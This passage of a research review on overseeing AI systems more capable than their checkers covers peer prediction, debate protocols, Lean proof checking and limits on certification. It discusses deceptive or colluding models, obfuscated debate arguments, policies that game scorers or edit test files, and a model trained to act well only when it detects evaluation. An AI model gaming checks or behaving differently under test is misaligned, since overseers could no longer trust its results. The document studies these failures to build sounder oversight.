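Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive participants among four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive participants scored higher than the honest ones once they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest ones still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The trend with the capability gap also appeared when the participants came from different model families, so the score measures more than similarity to a majority. But the deceptive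 models only followed the same instruction, and none had learned to coordinate its answers with the others. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion. In their slides, they propose large, diverse groups as a remedy but call this closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

Experiments with people give mixed results. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) discusses an experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for peer-prediction payments. However, the task took little effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

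Having a trusted grader check some of the essays may be a better remedy. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two ways to pay students for grading essays that the trusted grader hasn't checked: by peer prediction or with a fixed amount. The fixed payment gives a stronger guarantee of honesty with fewer trusted grades. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the comparison partly assumes its conclusion, but accepts that cues students can observe with little effort could still be a serious problem for peer prediction.

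### Optimization against the score

Qiu and colleagues take the training result as evidence that peer prediction withstands optimization pressure, but their experiment applied only limited pressure. The expert scored a fixed collection of answers, and the policy then learned from the resulting pairs. It never got to write new answers, see their scores and try again, so it could not discover what this expert gets wrong. The closest test of learned deception used a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback. Weak experts detected this model too, but it had learned to fool people rather than to exploit the peer-prediction score.

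A policy trained against the score for many rounds might raise it more easily by influencing the expert's forecast than by being informative. The expert predicts the target's whole answer, typically several hundred words of reasoning. If the source's text makes each of 400 tokens in that answer 1% more likely, the source gains 400 × ln 1.01, or about 4.0. Revealing which of two equally likely final answers the target chose adds at most ln 2, or about 0.69. A source could therefore gain a lot by imitating the target's phrasing or listing the steps the target will probably write. Nobody has shown that a policy would learn this. Imitation that carried no information wouldn't change an ideal expert's forecast, but it might change the forecast of a fixed model with 135 million parameters.

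Miller and colleagues recognized a related weakness. A rater with a separate hint about the next rater's opinion will sometimes skew their report toward that opinion. A policy that can predict the other participants well has many such hints.

The theorem assumes that the experts forecast as well as their information allows. The protocol includes a score for training them to do so, but the experiments did not use it. Qiu and colleagues list training participants and experts together as an open problem. Without joint training, the expert is a fixed target, like a reward model.

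### Honest reports and true ones

Even a perfect version of peer prediction would reward honesty without certifying truth. In the theorem, a participant is honest if it reports its own answer unchanged, whether or not that answer is correct. If every participant sincerely believes that the small circle turns three times, they all report 3, and the scores don't reveal the mistake.

A participant that knows more than all the others has a related problem. If its extra knowledge has no bearing on what they will say, revealing it earns no reward. Qiu and colleagues describe this case in their slides and again suggest a large and diverse group, in which no participant can be sure that it alone knows something. That helps only if another participant does know it. Peer prediction may therefore tolerate a wide gap between the participants and the expert, but it still needs peers about as capable as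 the best participant.

Measurements of correctness show how far the two can come apart. For participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues calculated the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was right:

| Judge's size | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
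| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than direct grading when the judge was small, but worse when it was large. For the two largest experts, higher peer-prediction scores were associated with slightly more wrong answers. Correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, and averages over whole subjects look better. With averages, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

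Since a poor choice of expert can reverse the ranking, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and using the best. This reintroduces ground truth into the method. A developer who applies the method to questions nobody can check has to assume that the expert that worked best on the checkable ones will also work on the others.

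## Debate and proof checking

Peer prediction can reward honest answers without establishing that they are true. A checker far weaker than the policy can establish this for some kinds of claim, with a known limit on how often it accepts a wrong answer. A simple example is a test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s for checking matrix multiplication.

### A test that no prover can beat

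Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, takes about a billion multiplications by the schoolbook method. Suppose a powerful but untrusted system, the *prover*, supplies a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. A much weaker *verifier* can test the claim as follows:

1. After receiving C, it draws a random vector r, a list of a thousand entries that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
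2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It rejects C if the results of steps 2 and 3 differ.

One trial takes about three million multiplications. A correct product always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. A wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. In the row with the nonzero entry, Dr equals that entry times r's jth value, plus a sum that does not depend on the jth value. For any given sum, at most one of the two possible jth values, 0 and 1, can make the total zero.

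For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose the prover claims (4, 6) and (10, 13), so that one entry is wrong:

| Random vector | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Reject |
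| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Reject |

Twenty independent trials all miss a wrong matrix product with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. This limit holds for every wrong matrix, so even a more capable prover cannot find one whose chance of passing exceeds it.

The prover must not know the random vector in advance. If it knew that the verifier would use (1, 1), it could submit the rows (10, 0) and (22, 0), which pass even though all four entries are wrong. If the matrix had more than twenty columns, a prover that knew all twenty vectors could solve linear equations to find a wrong product that passes every trial. Reusing secret vectors is also risky, because a policy in training could gradually learn from the verdicts which wrong products pass.

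When the verifier draws fresh random vectors for each check, past verdicts don't help a policy predict later ones. A wrong product can still pass by chance. If a policy submits a million wrong products, the chance that at least one passes twenty trials could be as high as 61%. Ten more trials per product reduce that maximum to about 0.1%. Each extra trial offsets a doubling in the number of submissions, so the verifier can keep the chance low with little extra computation.

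Freivalds' vectors work like a hidden test that the developer can easily replace. Algebra guarantees that any error in a matrix product, even a single wrong entry, shows up for at least half of all vectors. Random inputs protect other hidden tests less well, because a program that gives the wrong answer on one input in a billion will pass almost any random test.

### From one prover to two

Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an *interactive proof* if it is complete and sound. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. *Soundness*, as with proof checkers, limits the chance that any prover can convince the verifier of a false one.

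Most questions lack the algebraic structure that makes Freivalds' test work. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who wins without having to understand the whole argument. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, have both run a computation with 1,024 steps. Alice reports the final result and the result after step 512. If the final result is wrong, at least one half of the computation contains a mistake, and Bob points to a half that does. Repeating this for ten rounds leaves a single step for the judge to check, and twenty rounds are enough for a computation with a million steps.

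*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Alice writes a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function's execution. Bob disputes one step, a call to a software library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

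### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In both examples, Bob can find the mistake, but sometimes he knows only that there is one, not where it is. Suppose x is the product of two huge prime numbers and Alice claims that x is prime. A fast test shows that x is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob has to choose a range to dispute, and if he chooses wrongly, every claim Alice makes after that is true.

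If Bob guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance of staying on the trail in each round, or one in a million over six rounds. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can turn an easy question into hard ones and win even though both debaters know the answer is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments. The rules could require a debater to write out a complete argument that the judge can check at any point, but this gives up the efficiency of exploring only the disputed part.

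### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025 no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to give reasonable probabilities. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's estimate.
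2. Alice bets on whether Bob's estimate is too low or too high, or she declines to bet. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the main claim. This result settles Alice's bet. The further Bob's earlier estimate was from it, the more she wins or loses.
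5. Alice chooses a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the human judge's answer takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

Whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In the prime factor example, Bob can say that x is certainly not prime and that exactly one range contains a factor, with each range equally likely. Each of Alice's ten subclaims then has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so her average gain is zero. Betting that 90% is too high also gains her nothing on average. To profit on average, she would have to know where the factor is.

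Bob must give probabilities for combinations of subclaims, because probabilities for each subclaim alone could contradict his first estimate. If he gave each of the ten subclaims a 90% probability and treated them as independent, he would be giving x a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of being prime, when his first estimate was zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her from gaining much by lying, on average over the questions. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination equally likely, and corrects his estimates each time Alice could tell them from the truth, until she no longer can. The number of corrections is limited, so the resulting Bob needs only a limited multiple of Alice's computing power.

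Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. Another practical difficulty is that the limit on Bob's computing power contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims per round but about a billion for ten.

### The stability condition

An honest Alice needs protection too. Suppose that x really is prime and that Bob gives the same probabilities as before. He is certain that x is not prime, and he gives each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice can point to an error of only ten percentage points. If she divides a range into ten smaller ones, Bob can spread his 10% over them and be off by only one point on each. He is therefore penalized very little, even though his first answer was completely wrong.

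Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the conclusion would require errors in a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all studies), so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all of 100 subclaims being true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

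If the only argument Alice can find is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim. Instability does not help a false claim pass, so the stability requirement limits the method's usefulness rather than its safety. The available rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice wins more when Bob's error is exposed than she lost in earlier rounds.

The first version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability by conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others) instead of the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and joined the paper as its last three authors.

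### The October 2026 protocol

Several of the same researchers have since found a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let Bob choose the subclaim:

1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into subclaims, and says which of them are true. Her answers must imply her conclusion under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand.
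2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a set limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim for d levels, and the human judge decides the last one.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a modeling assumption, and she lists 66 that do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66, or 26%, chance of finding a false claim. The sensitivity is the inverse, 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice lists only 50 supporting papers, one false claim is enough to overturn the conclusion. Bob's chance of finding it is 2% and the sensitivity is 50, so Alice loses under any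 sensitivity limit below 50.

The same reasoning applies at every level. If Alice's answer is wrong, some of her answers to the subclaims must also be wrong, and correcting them would overturn her conclusion. Bob's weights give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of these wrong answers, which Alice must then defend at the next level. After d levels, the judge faces a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, unless Alice has already lost. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this lower bound is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would catch a false answer with 99% probability.

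| | Prover-estimator debate | October 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Estimate the probability of every combination of answers | Measure sensitivity and pick a subclaim at random |
| Protection against false answers | On average over many questions | On every question |
| When honesty is best | When Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it | Whatever the other debater does |

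The last row matters for training because under the older protocol, the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's and changes as she learns. In the new one, Bob can follow the same rule throughout. He also doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are true, so he can be much less capable than she is. His role is closer to that of Freivalds' random vector than to that of a rival expert. As with the vector, Alice has to commit to her answers before she learns which one Bob will pick.

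Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses the human judge only for verdicts. When every step has a sensitivity of at least 4 and there are three levels, a checker needs at least 58 human judgments to be right 95% of the time, even if it can see Alice's whole argument. The number grows as ρᵈ, where ρ is the sensitivity of each step and d is the number of levels, so checking long arguments with sensitive steps still takes many human judgments.

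Some interactive proofs avoid this problem by using the internal structure of the computation. They rewrite it as equations and test these at random points, which lets a weak verifier check very long computations with a single untrusted prover. To do the same for debate, the verifier would need something like the source code of human judgment. Li and colleagues consider this implausible but leave open whether another relaxation could help.

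### Experiments with language-model judges

Experiments on debate have mostly tested a looser version, in which two language models argue for different answers in ordinary prose and a third model or a person reads the transcript and decides. No theorem limits how often this judge makes a mistake.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48% without help to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. The judges also became more accurate when the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, which suggests that true answers were easier to defend.

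These judges had some outside evidence, because software checked the debaters' quotations against the story and marked the ones that matched, so a debater could not invent a passage unnoticed. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks. Judges were more accurate with debate than when a single model argued for an answer that might be right or wrong. Debate also improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks.

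A judge reading free-form prose is a learned check like any other, so a debater trained against it for long enough might find arguments it wrongly accepts. The theorems avoid this by assuming the judge answers the last small question correctly. The experiments do not test the obfuscated arguments the newer protocols are meant to handle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present their protocol as a guide for future training experiments, and how debate performs as the capability gap widens is a separate question.

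### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematical proofs fit the stability condition poorly, because one wrong step can invalidate a whole argument. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in *Lean*, a programming language for stating definitions, theorems and proofs precisely. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Because the kernel checks every step, it needs neither random sampling nor an opponent. It applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a person or an AI system that tried a million approaches.

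If the kernel works correctly, an invalid proof cannot pass, however hard the policy searches. But the kernel checks a proof only against the theorem as written in the file, so it cannot determine whether that theorem means what its author intended.

The Goldbach conjecture, for example, is the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalizes it but defines a prime as any whole number greater than 1, forgetting the condition about divisors. The proof is then trivial, since every even number n greater than 2 equals 2 + (n − 2), and both parts are greater than 1. Lean would correctly accept this proof, because the theorem is true under that definition.

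A policy that writes both the theorem and the proof could exploit such mistakes. If training rewards every file that Lean accepts, the policy can earn the reward by proving an easier statement with the same name. The developer can prevent this by choosing the statement in advance and not letting the policy edit it. People also have to check any definitions and extra assumptions the statement depends on. That is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it takes someone who understands the subject.

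### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an internal model, each with a Lean proof. Two months later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization.

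OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. Formalizing the argument would have exposed the error, because the proof checker's kernel would have rejected the step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and correcting statements or clarifying assumptions in others. A proof checker catches broken proofs but may not catch a statement that claims the wrong thing.

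Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack Lean verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The number of attempts matters much more for informal proofs than for formal ones. Suppose a model produces 300 correct proofs and 3,700 wrong ones, and an informal review accepts 95% of the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones. It accepts 285 correct proofs and 74 wrong ones, so about a fifth of the accepted proofs are wrong. If Lean checks faithful formalizations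 instead, it accepts none of the wrong proofs, however many attempts the model makes.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that a theorem is new or interesting. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the number-theory manuscripts. He considered only seven noteworthy, and just one had been formally verified, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

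### Two proofs of the same theorem

Another gap appeared in OpenAI's best-known mathematical result. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It published a written proof and a Lean formalization, and Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

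A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the two and found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

If Hansen is right, the theorem can be trusted even though the written argument cannot. The Lean code can be good evidence that the theorem is true, once experts have confirmed that it states the right problem. But it can be almost no help to someone who wants to learn a method from the paper and use it elsewhere, because Lean has not checked the written argument.

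Outsiders also need access to the proof. In October OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, so outside mathematicians cannot check the claim.

### What a weak checker needs

Freivalds' test, the debate protocols and Lean can all withstand a prover more capable than the checker, but only for a precise claim such as "C equals AB", not a vague one such as "this answer is helpful". Even a precise claim can leave out something important. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and may need further conditions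 on speed or security.

When a checker examines only part of the work, it also needs randomness or an opponent that the prover does not control. Freivalds' test draws a random vector after the answer is fixed, and in the October 2026 protocol, Bob chooses a subclaim at random. In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses the subclaim, but she does not control Bob's probabilities and can gain only if she can tell where they are wrong. Lean needs neither randomness nor an opponent because it checks everything. In all of these cases, the prover must also be unable to alter the checker or its verdict. The models that cheated in the Countdown-Code experiment could edit the file containing the test, and a proof checker would be no safer if the prover could edit its kernel.

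The last requirement is a trusted link between the claim and the quality that the developer wants. For a formal proof, this link is the translation into Lean, and for debate it is the human judge, whose verdict on the smallest claims counts as the truth. Small errors by the judge can grow on the way back to the original question. If each verdict has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the argument has three levels with a sensitivity of 4 at each, the conclusion could have up to a 4³ × 1%, or 64%, chance of being wrong. The worst case occurs when the errors fall together in the most damaging places, as they might if the judge has a consistent bias that Alice can exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error and debaters who hide information in their subclaims as open problems.

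They also suggest dividing the work between the two methods. Debaters would have to supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where a single wrong step matters, and would argue before a judge about claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For example, a claim that a new drug works might depend on a statistical formula, which Lean can check, and on the quality of dozens of trials, which the debaters would have to argue about.

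## What theorems say about certifying a more capable policy

Debate protocols and proof checkers can certify precise claims made by a more capable system. Developers also want to know broader things, such as whether a policy will behave safely in every situation. Several researchers have proved limits on what a check can establish about such questions. Each proof makes assumptions about the check, and the limit may not apply if a developer doesn't need one of those assumptions to hold.

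### Two policies with the same test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies what test results reveal about a policy. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The developer observes the policy in a finite set of situations.
- Policies can respond to cues that tend to accompany tests.
- Two possible policies behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

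The developer then cannot tell these two policies apart. The probability of any set of results depends only on the test procedure and on how the policy responds in the tested situations. Both are the same for the two policies, so each possible set of results has the same probability under either policy.

The third assumption does most of the work, but it is easy to satisfy. Santos-Grueiro simulates an agent that has to reach a goal without touching lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, while half of the layouts in actual use have none. One policy always avoids the lava. The other takes the safe path only where guardrails are dense, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Each policy ran for 100,000 episodes in each setting:

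| Policy | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

A developer who considered the two policies equally likely before the tests should still do so afterward, because their pass rates are nearly identical. More tests of the same kind would not help, but a single layout without guardrails probably would, since the second policy fails on nearly all of those. The theorem would then apply to another pair of policies, one of which responds to some cue that the new tests don't vary. For any finite set of tests, some possible policy passes them all and misbehaves elsewhere. This does not mean that training is likely to produce such a policy, or that one policy could pass every set of tests.

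The problem becomes practical when a policy can recognize tests, because it can then behave well whenever it detects one. To show that a language model can do this, Santos-Grueiro trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model gave the right label every time on new prompts. In 2,880 cases with reworded announcements, it gave the right label only 15.9% of the time and no valid label two thirds of the time. So such a policy can be built deliberately, but rewording the announcements disrupted this one. A more capable policy might rely on subtler cues.

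Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a policy can exploit such cues. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between what the policy observes and whether it is being tested. If tests and real use are equally common, the probability of any behavior can differ between them by at most √(2I). If the policy's only cue lets it guess correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points. Developers can therefore learn more from tests that closely resemble real use, such as replays of real requests. But a 10-point difference could still be disastrous if the action is harmful enough, and even perfectly realistic tests can only show that failures are rare.

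### Training records that fit different levels of correctness

Moya and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that wrong accepted responses cannot be detected from training records. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 50% of a policy's responses at the start of training and 80% at the end. The training record would be the same whether the policy's accuracy rose from 50% to 80%, or fell from 45% to 30% while wrong accepted responses rose from 5% to 50%.

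Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong is not enough to tell which ones are. Moya and colleagues consider a monitor that relies on the record alone. They prove that, for any accepted response, there is a set of correctness labels that fits the record and under which the monitor is wrong about that response with probability at least one half.

The proof treats every set of labels consistent with the verifier as possible, so it excludes outside knowledge of what a correct response looks like. A monitor that can do arithmetic, for example, can reject an accepted response that claims 7 × 8 is 54, using information that the verifier's verdicts do not contain. An audit also adds information, because each true label rules out every set of labels that contradicts it.

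### Why no rulebook accepts every safe program

Checking a program by reading its code has limits, as testing does, even though the code determines everything the program will do. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI system and decides which may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action. The gatekeeper accepts a program only if it finds a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a fixed procedure can check. Pérez-Acle proves that, even with unlimited time, no such gatekeeper can accept every safe program while rejecting every unsafe one.

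The proof uses the halting problem. No procedure can confirm that a computation runs forever in every case where it does. For any computation, someone can write a program that runs it and performs the forbidden action if the computation stops. That program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so a gatekeeper with certificates for all safe programs could confirm every such case, which is impossible.

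One such program searches the even numbers for a counterexample to the Goldbach conjecture and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Certifying it as safe would amount to proving the conjecture.

Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because running one long enough exposes the violation. Pérez-Acle shows that violations of other rules can't always be confirmed. If a program must eventually answer every request, for example, no procedure can confirm all the programs that comply or all those that don't.

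For any gatekeeper that never accepts an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the gatekeeper fails to accept. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. No such certificate exists, because the program would then be unsafe and the gatekeeper never accepts an unsafe program. The program therefore searches forever and is safe. It is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's checking procedure.

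The gatekeeper loses very little by rejecting this program, so useful checks are still possible under the theorem. A gatekeeper needs a checkable set that contains every program it must accept and no unsafe ones. It can reject the remaining safe programs. For example, the eBPF verifier, which checks small extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe. A proof checker likewise accepts only claims that come with a proof.

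Such caution can rule out many safe programs. Pérez-Acle checked every possible program in a very simple finite model against the rule that the forbidden action must not appear anywhere. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

A time limit makes the check possible, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox until time runs out. But a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than running the program in every case. A program could run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts, so any verdict that arrives before the time limit would be wrong. By the same reasoning, a gatekeeper that is always right needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

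This result applies only to a checker that must accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Under that requirement, it comes close to showing that a weak checker cannot certify a stronger system. A checker that must reject every unsafe program but may also reject safe ones can be very small.

Programs that cause these problems are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps exposed every unsafe program whose status could be settled. This result offers limited reassurance about a policy trained to get programs past a gatekeeper, because such a policy does not generate programs at random.

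### How hard verification is in the worst case

The halting problem doesn't apply to a neural network that runs for a fixed number of steps on a finite set of inputs, because a checker could in principle try every input. That was practical for the access rules in the audit experiment, which had 124,416 combinations of features. But 300 yes-or-no features would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, which is too many to try.

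*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on whether there is a general shortcut for verifying networks. Verifying even simple properties of one common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For one idealized type of transformer, the network design behind most language models, verification belongs to a much harder class of problems. For architectures that can run any program, no procedure can always decide whether such a property holds.

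Proving a network safe can be extremely hard because the network could encode a logic puzzle and act harmfully only on an input that solves it. The proof would then have to show that the puzzle has no solution. But many puzzles are easy, and developers don't have to build networks that encode the hard ones. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that particular systems or properties may be easy to verify. A developer can also require a policy to supply a proof along with its work. Checking the proof can be easy even if finding it is hard.

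*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws a far stronger conclusion, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. It claims, similarly to the other hardness results, that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete. This would mean that a single harmful input is enough to prove a policy unsafe, but there is no known way to give every safe policy a short proof of safety. However, the paper uses an unusually demanding standard, counting a policy as safe only if someone has proved that no possible input leads to catastrophic harm.

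The rest of the argument is less convincing. Yao reasons that developers use machine learning because they can't list every rule, that teaching a rule takes comprehensive examples, and that producing those examples would require a complete list of the rules. But models can generalize from incomplete examples, and people often recognize a bad output that they hadn't listed in advance.

Yao also claims that safe policies have measure zero, so a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But training does not pick policies at random, and a set of measure zero can be easy to construct. A circle has measure zero in a plane, for example, and can be drawn with a compass. The claim is therefore little evidence about whether training can produce a safe policy.

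In another theorem, Yao claims that the tolerable error must approach zero as AI systems become more capable. The stated assumption is only that society's tolerance for catastrophe keeps falling, and it could keep falling yet level off above zero. Yao also calls safety "highly compressible" in one passage and the rules of safety incompressible in another. Yao's work still supports the narrower point that developers should not expect a fast procedure that can certify every possible network.

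### Effort moves to what the score measures

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) builds on an economic model of employees whose pay depends on only some of their tasks. In its model, a policy's work has N qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only K of them, where K < N. The policy divides limited effort among the qualities, and each additional unit of effort on a quality improves it less than the previous unit did.

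The policy's objective combines what its developer values with the score, which has weight λ. A quality that the developer values at w and that counts for r in the score has a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w in this objective. A quality that the score doesn't measure has a weight of only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that the policy never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the developer would want, and usually puts in less. The work as a whole is worse than the same effort could have produced.

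For example, suppose a report has two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. Total quality is highest when effort is split evenly. If the score rewards only the first quality and λ is 0.5, the policy weights the two qualities at 1 and 0.5 and puts 80% of its effort into the first, which leaves total quality 5% below the maximum. At λ = 0.9, the first quality gets 99% of the effort, and total quality is 23% below the maximum.

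In this example, doubling the policy's total effort would still improve both qualities by 41%. The theorem therefore proves neglect relative to the best use of effort, but not reward hacking in the usual sense, where quality falls as the score rises.

The distortion comes from qualities that don't affect the score, so the number of scores also matters less than Wang and Huang suggest. They argue that a single overall score leaves nearly everything else uncontrolled because it gives the policy only one dimension of feedback. But if the single score in the example were the sum of the two qualities, the policy would divide its effort equally between them. Evaluators who can check only some qualities can still give every quality some influence by choosing at random which ones to check, as long as the policy can't predict the choice.

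Wang and Huang also prove that coverage shrinks as a policy gets more tools, assuming that a fixed share of tool pairs creates a new quality to check and that evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that checks five qualities per tool covers 91% of the total in the first case and 10% in the second.

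All of this assumes that the policy does not interfere with the evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, a policy will put some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Additional honest effort brings diminishing returns, while the returns to manipulation may grow with capability, so at some point manipulation would bring the larger return. They further conjecture that increasing the policy's capability could then worsen the results for its developer.

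The paper acknowledges that it proves neither conjecture. The argument assumes that an evaluation covers no more of a policy's work, and possibly less, as the policy becomes more capable. It also assumes that the advantage of manipulation changes with capability in a regular way, which the paper has not verified in general. Stronger coding agents show smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores, which suggests that capability can also make an evaluation more informative. But the OpenAI agents that spent days trying to get their scorer to accept cheats show that policies sometimes target the evaluation. Neither observation establishes whether there is a threshold.

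### Measuring oversight across a capability gap

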